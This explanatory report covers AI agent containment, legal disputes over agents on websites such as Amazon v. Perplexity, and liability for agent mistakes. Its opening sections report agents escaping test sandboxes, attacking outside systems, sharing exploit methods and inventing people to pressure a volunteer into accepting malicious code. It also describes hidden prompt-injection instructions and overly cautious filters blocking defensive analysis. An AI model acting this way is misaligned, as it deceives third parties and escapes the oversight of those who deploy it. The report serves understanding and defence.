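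Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to The News, it blamed a mistake by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access during a test. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it also changed that company's systems. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a full account would follow.

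The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

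AISI had disabled the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI hadn't specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with safety training. It has since concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test the boundaries, and now requires a reason to grant internet access.

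### How far walls can be relied on

Any confinement becomes less reliable as models get stronger, and models have improved quickly. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had been reviewed by security specialists. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

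The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A security team that noticed the intrusion might have stopped it. However, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed theirs, so a test without active defenders is somewhat realistic. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

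Agents still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

AISI's test also involved breaking into a network, which isn't quite the same as breaking out of a sandbox. A company network contains many programs, accounts and connections, any of which may have a flaw. A virtual machine with no network and a few files has much less to attack. Confinement is therefore most reliable for agents that need very little from outside, and every package service or web proxy added for convenience weakens it. Even though GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve AISI's network, some of its agents got into Hugging Face's servers using methods that other agents had shared.

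### Isolation and restraint together

Besides sandboxing an agent, a developer can rely on its restraint, meaning its willingness to stay within its task even when it could go further. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer would want both. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, 5% of them try to get out, and the sandbox stops 99% of attempts. About five of the 500 agents that try will escape. If better training and instructions cut the number that try to five, the expected number of escapes falls to 0.05, or an average of one for every 20 batches of 10,000 agents.

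That calculation treats each attempt as separate. If agents can share what they find, the first one to escape can tell the others how to follow. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 agents escapes is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and the other 499 may then get out too. If only five try, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.9%. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore nearly as important as keeping them off the internet, and confinement has to withstand far fewer attempts when most agents refrain from trying to escape.

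A model's restraint is harder to inspect than a sandbox, because nobody can list the circumstances in which a model will overstep the way an engineer can list the addresses a sandbox can reach. More capable models don't necessarily show more restraint. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Restraint also depends on the agent having accurate information, which Anthropic's models lacked when they were instructed that everything was simulated.

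Overly cautious safety filters can hinder defence. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' safety filters blocked analysis of the attack code. A filter that sees only the code can't tell whether it came from an investigator or an attacker. Bailey reports that the company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

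How much a developer has to rely on an agent's own restraint depends on the job. An agent fixing a payroll program can do most of its work in a virtual machine with made-up salaries and pre-downloaded packages. If it ignores its instructions, it can reach very little. An agent booking a flight to Oslo needs the live web, the user's login and a means of payment, and a sandbox that kept it from misusing them would also keep it from buying the ticket. A low spending limit and a payment service that requires the user's approval can still work if the model's judgement fails.

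## May a website lawfully shut out an agent that its user has sent?

Even when a user gives an agent narrow permissions and keeps it within them, the airline may not want it on its site. In the United States, usually no law stops the airline from trying to block the agent. If the agent gets past the block, the airline has to persuade a court to intervene. Site owners have mainly relied on hacking law, contract law, and an old property claim called trespass to chattels.

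### Access and authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to get into other people's computers without permission, and it lets victims sue. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a "protected" computer without authorization or beyond it, that the defendant obtained information as a result, and that the plaintiff lost at least $5,000 within a year. Practically every computer on the internet is protected, so most disputes are about what "access" and "authorization" mean.

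People act without authorization if they have no right to use the computer at all. They exceed authorized access if they may use the computer but enter a part that is closed to them. Van Buren v. United States concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work.

The Supreme Court ruled for the sergeant in 2021. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, people exceed their authorized access when they open files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a login, can bar access, or whether a written rule can too. That question matters for agents because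 many sites object to them only in their written terms.

In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, hiQ collected LinkedIn's public profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held in 2022 that scraping pages anyone can open probably isn't access without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An agent that reads a public timetable is therefore fairly safe under the CFAA, at least in those states.

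Facebook v. Power Ventures is much less helpful to agents. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks at once, and its users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, so Power switched to others. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that continued access after such a letter is unauthorized.

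The judges in that case compared Power to a visitor who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but walks into the bank with a shotgun. The friend can let the visitor open the box, but the bank can still refuse him entry. On that reasoning, a traveller's consent wouldn't protect an agent's developer once the airline had told the developer to stay out.

### Contract and trespass

A site can also forbid agents in its terms of service, even on pages with no access barrier. LinkedIn lost to hiQ on hacking law, but according to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against doing so again.

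A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A customer who accepted a site's terms when opening an account clearly agreed, but an agent reading a public page may have no account. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data, a data company, from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. The agent's developer may not have accepted a site's terms either, although the site can argue that the developer caused its users to break the terms they had accepted.

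Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a computer. In 2000, eBay used it against Bidder's Edge, a service that let shoppers search many auction sites at once. The Bidder's Edge crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and made up about 1.5% of its daily traffic. Although this was too little to slow the site noticeably, the judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop the crawling because other companies would probably follow if the court allowed it. Twenty crawlers sending that many requests would have made up about 23% of eBay's traffic, with other traffic unchanged.

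California's Supreme Court narrowed this claim three years later in Intel v. Hamidi. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel objected to the distraction, but the emails hadn't damaged its computers or stopped them from working properly. The court held that without such harm, or the threat of it, there was no trespass. It read the eBay case as one where the judge had found such a threat.

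An airline could therefore sue over server load more easily than over lost advertising. One traveller's 840 fare searches would hardly count as harm, but the 8.4 million searches made by 10,000 such travellers might, particularly if they all used the same developer's agent and the airline sued the developer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, then changed course. Amazon found Comet in the store in August 2025, identifying itself as Google Chrome. That name alone doesn't show an intention to hide, but Perplexity also declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant.

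Amazon set up a technical barrier on August 19. Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which relies on Amazon's complaint.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the suit bullying. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that Amazon should welcome easier shopping but cared more about showing people advertisements. Both companies had money at stake, since Amazon earns a lot from those advertisements and Perplexity told the court that it could lose its "first-mover advantage" in AI shopping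 under an injunction.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from letting the Assistant into customers' password-protected accounts. Using reasoning close to that in Power Ventures, she found that Amazon would probably win because permission from customers did not count as permission from Amazon. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon met the $5,000 requirement partly by counting the time its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

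The order never took effect. It was due to start on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that day. Three of its judges cancelled the order on August 4. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10.

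### Who accessed Amazon

The August ruling depends on how the Assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) follows the court's own description. For a logged-in customer, a simplified version runs like this:

| From | To | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| User's browser | Amazon | A request for a page, with the user's session cookie |
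| Amazon | User's browser | The page |
| Assistant, on the user's computer | Perplexity | A screenshot and the user's instructions |
| Perplexity | Assistant | The next action, such as clicking a button |
| User's browser | Amazon | The request that the click produces |

Perplexity's servers and Amazon's never contact each other. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part because they determined where the Assistant should click. The judges replied that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

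The Assistant couldn't have broken the law either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. That definition includes companies, so this reading protects only the software, and Perplexity still needed the argument about who contacted Amazon.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which requires courts to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon had been a crime, its customers might have been guilty of helping. The judges also found Amazon's evidence that it needed an urgent order unpersuasive. According to Cooley's summary, they considered the complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price to be weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them.

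The ruling had to be consistent with two earlier cases. In Power Ventures, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. In Meta v. BrandTotal, a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and a trial court found no access. The Assistant does more than that extension because it clicks, but Perplexity's servers likewise never contacted the site.

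The direction of the requests can't be the whole test. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's system has surely accessed the bank, even if the criminal's own computer never contacts it. In Amazon's case, by contrast, the laptop's owner asked for the shopping. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the judges noted that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user" as well as on Perplexity's servers. The user's direction becomes weaker as the task becomes vaguer. A user who asks for a particular brand of coffee has plainly chosen to visit the shop, but one who says "keep the house stocked" may not know which shops the agent enters.

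### An agent on the developer's servers

If an agent runs on its developer's servers, as Google-Agent does, the first and last rows of the table begin with the developer instead of the user's browser. Cooley's lawyers consider such agents riskier, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their tools visit.

A reasonable counterargument is that someone who browses from a rented computer in a data centre is still the person visiting the site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's (2026) post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, cites the Cablevision case, in which customers recorded television programmes on a cable company's machines. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A judge could similarly decide that a user who sends a hosted agent is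 the one visiting the site.

But Power's users had also asked for its service, and Power still lost. The court in that case assumed that Power had accessed Facebook without examining the question closely, which leaves some room for a different answer. For now, the CFAA position of a developer in the Ninth Circuit looks roughly like this:

| Where the agent's browser runs | Public pages | Pages behind the user's login |
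|---|---|---|
| User's computer | Low risk: no gate, and the user makes the visit | Low risk if the agent works like Comet's Assistant |
| Developer's servers | Low risk: no gate | Unsettled, and serious once the site has told the developer to stay out |

The distinction gives developers a reason to run agents in the user's own browser. A hosted agent with a narrow token and a signed identity would be safer for the user and easier for the site to manage, but its developer would face more legal risk unless the site had agreed to issue the token.

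### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they had not created "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists what they didn't decide, including whether Amazon had authorized the Assistant or proved a $5,000 loss. The result could also change if a developer had more control over its agent. The judges were predicting who would win based on an early record, and a trial could still turn up different facts.

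The August ruling lifted the March injunction without rejecting the idea that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. If another court finds that a developer did access a site, the site's permission will matter again, and Power Ventures remains the governing case.

Other claims remain available. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass, interference with a site's contracts, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

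That footnote creates a problem for users, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Amazon can close a customer's account, which could hurt the customer far more than one automated purchase hurts Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could even bring hacking claims against users. The judges plainly disliked that prospect, which was one reason for their decision, but they didn't rule it out.

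Supporters see the decision as protection for ordinary software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and others. EFF later welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct, and noted that the court had praised its explanation of the system. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also opposed Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. That reading could also threaten journalists and researchers who use automated tools on sites whose owners object.

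McCarthy, who had called the trial court's decision "shockingly poor", thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Goldman is less sure. Letting sites enforce every rule about who may visit would make everyday browsing legally risky, but Amazon had said very clearly that it didn't want these agents, and site owners need legal support against hostile visitors.

Goldman also cites Ticketmaster's successful 2007 case against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. RMG seems to have helped disguise the brokers' requests by routing them through its own network addresses. If the law treated only the person who starts the software as accessing a site, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue every broker separately. Goldman suspects that courts will instead examine how much help each developer gives, which would make lawsuits expensive and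 their results hard to predict.

### Amazon turns to contract

On September 20, 2026, while its case was still unresolved, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

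The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rest on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also alleged that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the appeals court. If that evidence concerns which computers contact Amazon, it could undermine the main fact behind the August ruling, but so far the contradiction is only Amazon's allegation.

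Some of Amazon's complaints about Muse are about safety, and evidence could settle them. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, because they go into secure storage that the agent uses without reading. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, but that complaint is mostly about who gets to influence the customer.

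An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which they said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app builds its own business around the restaurants it lists. An agent buying coffee through a customer's existing account is more like a neighbour picking up the customer's order. Muse also resembles a delivery app, since Meta offers it to a very large number of people and decides how it works.

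### Can anyone stop a site from blocking?

A court once ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, a company that scraped its public profiles. The court granted this preliminary injunction while the case was under way, because losing access threatened to destroy hiQ's business. The injunction depended on hiQ's existing contracts with its customers, and hiQ eventually lost the case, so the order gives little support to a general right for agents to access websites.

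The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can already act against deceptive practices. That power might cover a shop that told customers it blocked all agents for security while quietly admitting agents from companies that paid it.

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice, but only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A traveller whose agent can't search an airline's site can usually avoid the injury by searching the site themselves. A disabled customer who can use the site only through an agent would find the injury harder to avoid, and disability law might help them more directly.

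The FTC could also challenge a website's blocking of outside agents as an unfair method of competition. But American courts rarely force even a dominant company to deal with its rivals. The FTC would have a better case against a platform that blocked outside agents to protect a monopoly than against one that simply preferred its own.

Some of the agency's powers favour the site. The BOTS Act of 2016 bans getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for large public events. If an agent got around such a control to buy extra concert tickets, the people responsible for it could be breaking the law, even if every buyer had asked for a ticket.

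### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The bill would give users the right to have an agent use a large platform on their behalf. Platforms with more than 50 million users in the United States would have to provide a separate interface for agents. Agents would owe duties to their users, and the bill also provides for registration with the FTC.

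With a separate interface, agents wouldn't need the user's password or a logged-in browser, and the platform could issue limited tokens, count requests and recognise who was calling. The platform would also gain considerable control over what agents could do. A shop could offer them a slow interface that left out discounts, or one that returned sponsored products first. A right to delegate therefore needs some standard for what the interface must include, or it may be of little use to users even when their agents are let in.

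The duties to users address Whitt's worry about "double agents" that secretly serve someone else. Registration could help a platform find out who is responsible for an agent, although registering is much easier for Meta than for a person who runs OpenClaw at home. If platforms could turn away everyone who hadn't registered, the new right might mostly benefit users of a few big companies' agents.

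The size threshold leaves out most of the web. A small airline, a theatre or a local newspaper could still refuse agents, and hacking, contract and trespass law would continue to govern any dispute. The new right wouldn't help the Lisbon traveller if the best flight was with a small airline that blocks agents.

The bill is not law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

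### The European Union

EU law gives users stronger rights over their data than American law does, but it doesn't create a general right to send an agent. The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. They must let users take their data elsewhere, free of charge, and give third parties authorised by the user continuous, real-time access to it. A customer could use this rule to give an agent a record of past purchases, but the rule doesn't require the platform to let the agent place orders.

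The act also requires gatekeepers to open certain features of their operating systems to competitors. In January 2026, the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google should do this for Android features that Google's own AI services use. An agent on a phone may depend more on these features than on any website's consent.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars, tractors and washing machines. A driver can have the car's data sent to another company, so an agent could use the real mileage to compare insurance offers. Gatekeepers can't receive the data, which would rule out an agent run by Google or Meta. The right does not extend to ordinary websites.

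Banking comes closest to what Warner proposes. EU payment rules require banks to let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. Most banks offer a separate interface for this. Regulators foresaw that a bank might neglect an interface built for its competitors, so the rules generally require a fallback through the customer's normal online banking, unless the authorities exempt the bank. The scheme relies on licences and detailed technical standards, which would be hard to extend to every shop and agent.

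European sites can often rely on their terms to shut out agents. Ryanair sued PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison service that had automatically collected fares from Ryanair's site although the site's terms forbade it. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database law doesn't stop a site from imposing such limits by contract if that law doesn't protect the site's database. Whether the contract is valid depends on national law. An agent comparing fares for its user could face the same objection.

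### The Doubao phone in China

In China, app companies settled the largest dispute so far in days rather than months, without going to court. On December 1, 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a prototype phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built in. A system permission that ordinary apps can't get let the agent see the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps.

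Within days, users reported that WeChat, China's main messaging app, was logging them out or not letting them log in. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that it had taken no special action and that existing security measures might have been the cause. Shopping and payment apps also resisted the agent. ByteDance switched off the agent's ability to operate WeChat, then announced further limits on its use with banking and payment apps, some games, and apps that reward people for activity.

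The companies had some good reasons for caution, because software that can read any screen and tap any button could also read private chats or approve a payment. But they were also protecting their own position. Alibaba lets customers use an agent in its apps only if the agent is Alibaba's own. In January 2026, it connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping, travel and payment services so that users could order and pay from a single conversation.

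Chinese regulators have acted against similar barriers before, telling the country's big internet companies in 2021 to stop blocking links to each other's services. But allowing links is a much smaller demand than accepting an agent that acts inside an app. Chinese competition law also helps the platforms. A revision in force since October 2025 forbids companies from improperly obtaining a competitor's data by getting around its technical protections.

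Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, ByteDance would have had a fairly good defence to a hacking claim, because the taps came from the user's own phone at the user's request. This made no difference in practice, because WeChat could log the user out. Similarly, Perplexity's victory in August prevents Amazon from using the CFAA against the Assistant for now, but doesn't require Amazon to let the Assistant in.

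## Who is accountable for what a roaming agent does?

An agent that a site has let in can still do something its user regrets. Suppose the Lisbon traveller tells an agent to "book a good hotel in Oslo for the weekend" and lets it use a card, but sets no price limit. The agent finds a travel blog whose author earns a commission on each booking. The blog recommends one hotel and promises free cancellation. The agent goes to the hotel's website and pays $1,200 for a non-refundable room, although similar hotels nearby cost $600. The traveller notices the next morning.

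### Who might have to pay

The traveller probably has to pay the hotel, at least at first. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software make a contract for its user even if nobody looked at the terms. Treating the agent like a human representative leads to the same result, because someone who hands over a card and asks for a good hotel has authorised a booking, and $1,200 isn't an absurd price for one.

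The same law lets people cancel some orders they place by mistake through a seller's automated system, such as booking ten rooms instead of one, if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly. It is unclear whether a mistake by the buyer's own software counts. Even if it does, the traveller would struggle to cancel if the hotel's site showed a confirmation page and the agent clicked through it.

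The customer's bank may not cover the loss either. US law caps what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, but a charge may count as authorised if the cardholder gave the agent the card. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their banking credentials would bear the losses. Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) reports that the bank also blocks outside agents it catches logging in with customers' credentials.

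If a human travel agent ignored a price limit, the traveller could demand compensation from that person. Nobody can sue a program, so the traveller has to turn to the company that built or runs it, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes. The traveller could argue in a product liability case that a booking agent should check the cancellation terms on the payment page, but American courts generally don't award compensation for purely financial losses in such cases. That leaves the contract and consumer protection law. The AI AGENT Act's duties to users could support a stronger claim if Congress passed the bill.

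The hotel probably owes nothing if its payment page plainly stated that the room was non-refundable. If it hid the condition, or paid the blogger to promise free cancellation, the traveller may have a claim for deceptive selling. The case is harder if a person would have seen the warning but an agent would have missed it, for example because it was inside an image. The test in consumer law is generally whether an ordinary person would be misled, and it is unsettled how that applies when software does the reading. EU shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but hotel bookings for fixed dates are exempt.

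The blog's author is the most blameworthy if the promise was a deliberate lie, but may be hard to find and unable to pay. Fraud claims have also traditionally required that a person was deceived, and here only a program read the lie. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, but not every country's law is as explicit. An author who mistakenly described the hotel's old cancellation policy may owe nothing.

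### Records

Several of these answers depend on facts that the traveller can't prove from memory:

| Question | Useful record | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The signed request, the agent's ID, the model and software version | Hotel, developer |
| For whom? | The user's account or delegation token | Developer, login provider |
| Under what grant? | The exact instruction, any price limit, any approval | Developer, payment service |
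| What did it read? | The blog page as it was at the time | Developer |
| What did it do? | The terms on the payment page, the click, the payment | Hotel, developer |

A single log entry could change the outcome. If the log contains a $600 limit, the developer's software overspent. If the traveller approved a screen showing "$1,200, non-refundable", a claim against the developer would be much weaker. If the blog contained a hidden instruction to choose that hotel, the blog's author was an attacker, and the dispute with the developer would be about whether its defences were good enough.

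*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes activity logs as records of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept as brief summaries or complete transcripts. It suggests that both the deployer (the company that runs an agent and offers it to users) and the sites the agent visits should keep logs, because each has different information. The hotel knows what its payment page displayed, but not what was promised on the blog. If the agent started a helper to make the booking, investigators need the helper's log too.

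*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that software which asks for a user's approval can record the answer as evidence of who was responsible. But most developers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that anybody understood the request. A company could also add approval screens mainly to shift blame to its users.

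Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol, nicknamed Poppy, that would let an agent identify itself to a business and get its customer's permission. Hong reports that it is meant to cover everything from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. If the protocol also gave both sides a copy of the permission, neither would have to rely on the other's records.

### Making a log tamper-evident

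The developer holds most of the evidence and may be the one the traveller is suing. A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint from both the entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the amount in the new entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose that the traveller had set a $600 limit:

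| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit: $600 | 600 | 18 |
| Price shown: $1,200 | 10 × 18 + 1,200 = 1,380 | 22 |
| Price paid: $1,200 | 10 × 22 + 1,200 = 1,420 | 62 |

If the developer later changes the limit to $1,500 to make the booking look authorised, the fingerprints become 45, 1 and 46. The developer could replace all three, so somebody else must hold a copy of the last one. If the traveller's phone received the original last fingerprint, 62, when the agent paid, the altered log won't match it.

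In the toy version, limits of $600 and $697 both give the fingerprint 18. Real systems use hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find a second entry with the same fingerprint. But even a perfect chain only shows that nobody changed the log afterwards, so if the software recorded the wrong limit, the chain will preserve the error.

### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to settle the hotel dispute would also record where the traveller slept, perhaps who stayed with them, and every page the agent read. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, records about agents will amount to records about their users. These records would also be easier to monitor than people's own activities, because a few deployers would hold many of them.

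The paper's remedies mostly limit who can see the logs. A regulator studying how often agents overspend needs only totals, while an investigator who wants one traveller's log could be required to show a compelling need to an independent adjudicator. A developer can also keep personal details outside the chain and store only their cryptographic hashes in it, each calculated with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. The developer can later delete the details without breaking the chain, but this destroys the evidence.

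Some business customers don't want logs, and deployers sell them services that don't keep any. A monitor that checks each action as it happens can stop a suspicious payment without storing the conversation, but it leaves little evidence for a dispute months later.

### Undoing the booking

The traveller would probably prefer a cancelled booking to a lawsuit. Chan, Wei and colleagues call the means of reversing an agent's actions "rollbacks", and point out that banks already reverse fraudulent payments. US rules require airlines to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking or hold a fare for that long, if the flight is at least a week away. A hotel could give agents' users the same 24 hours to cancel.

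Hotels may resist rollbacks because they can't plan around bookings that might disappear. Rollbacks also create moral hazard, meaning people take less care when somebody else bears the cost of their mistakes. Developers would have less reason to build good checks, and users would have less reason to set a price limit. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks through insurance, with users paying a premium and a share of each loss. If 2% of bookings go wrong and each mistake costs $600, full cover costs at least $12 a booking. If users pay the first $100 of any loss, the cover costs at least $10 a booking, and users have a reason to be careful.

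Some actions have no rollback. A bank can return the $1,200, but nobody can make an attacker forget a passport number.

### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm alleged in the lawsuit. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) reproduces the text of the law.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) identifies no defendant who had won with this excuse. It gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

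Under AB 316, the traveller would still have to prove every part of a claim against the developer, and the developer could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the blogger was more at fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, although two business groups had feared that the bill would keep out evidence about how an AI system worked. The law also applies to users, so if the hotel sued the traveller for an unpaid bill, the traveller couldn't argue in defence that the agent had acted alone.

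### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will treat software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 of that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules, although a major update may count as a new product.

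The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, but one that merely uses an agent in its business generally doesn't. Several of the rules suit agents well:

- A manufacturer can't use its terms of service to avoid liability to the injured person.
- Somebody else's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a hidden instruction exploits a defect in an agent, the developer can't deduct the attacker's share, though it may owe less if the user was also at fault.
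- Manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have described for years.
- If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has told it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise.

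The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a developer that never kept a log has no log to disclose. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. That may help a claimant when the agent left no records, but it is less certain than a duty to keep them.

None of this helps the traveller, because the directive doesn't cover money lost on a bad booking. It covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The person whose OpenClaw agent deleted an entire inbox would have a better case if the messages were personal. But the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and that exemption might apply to OpenClaw.

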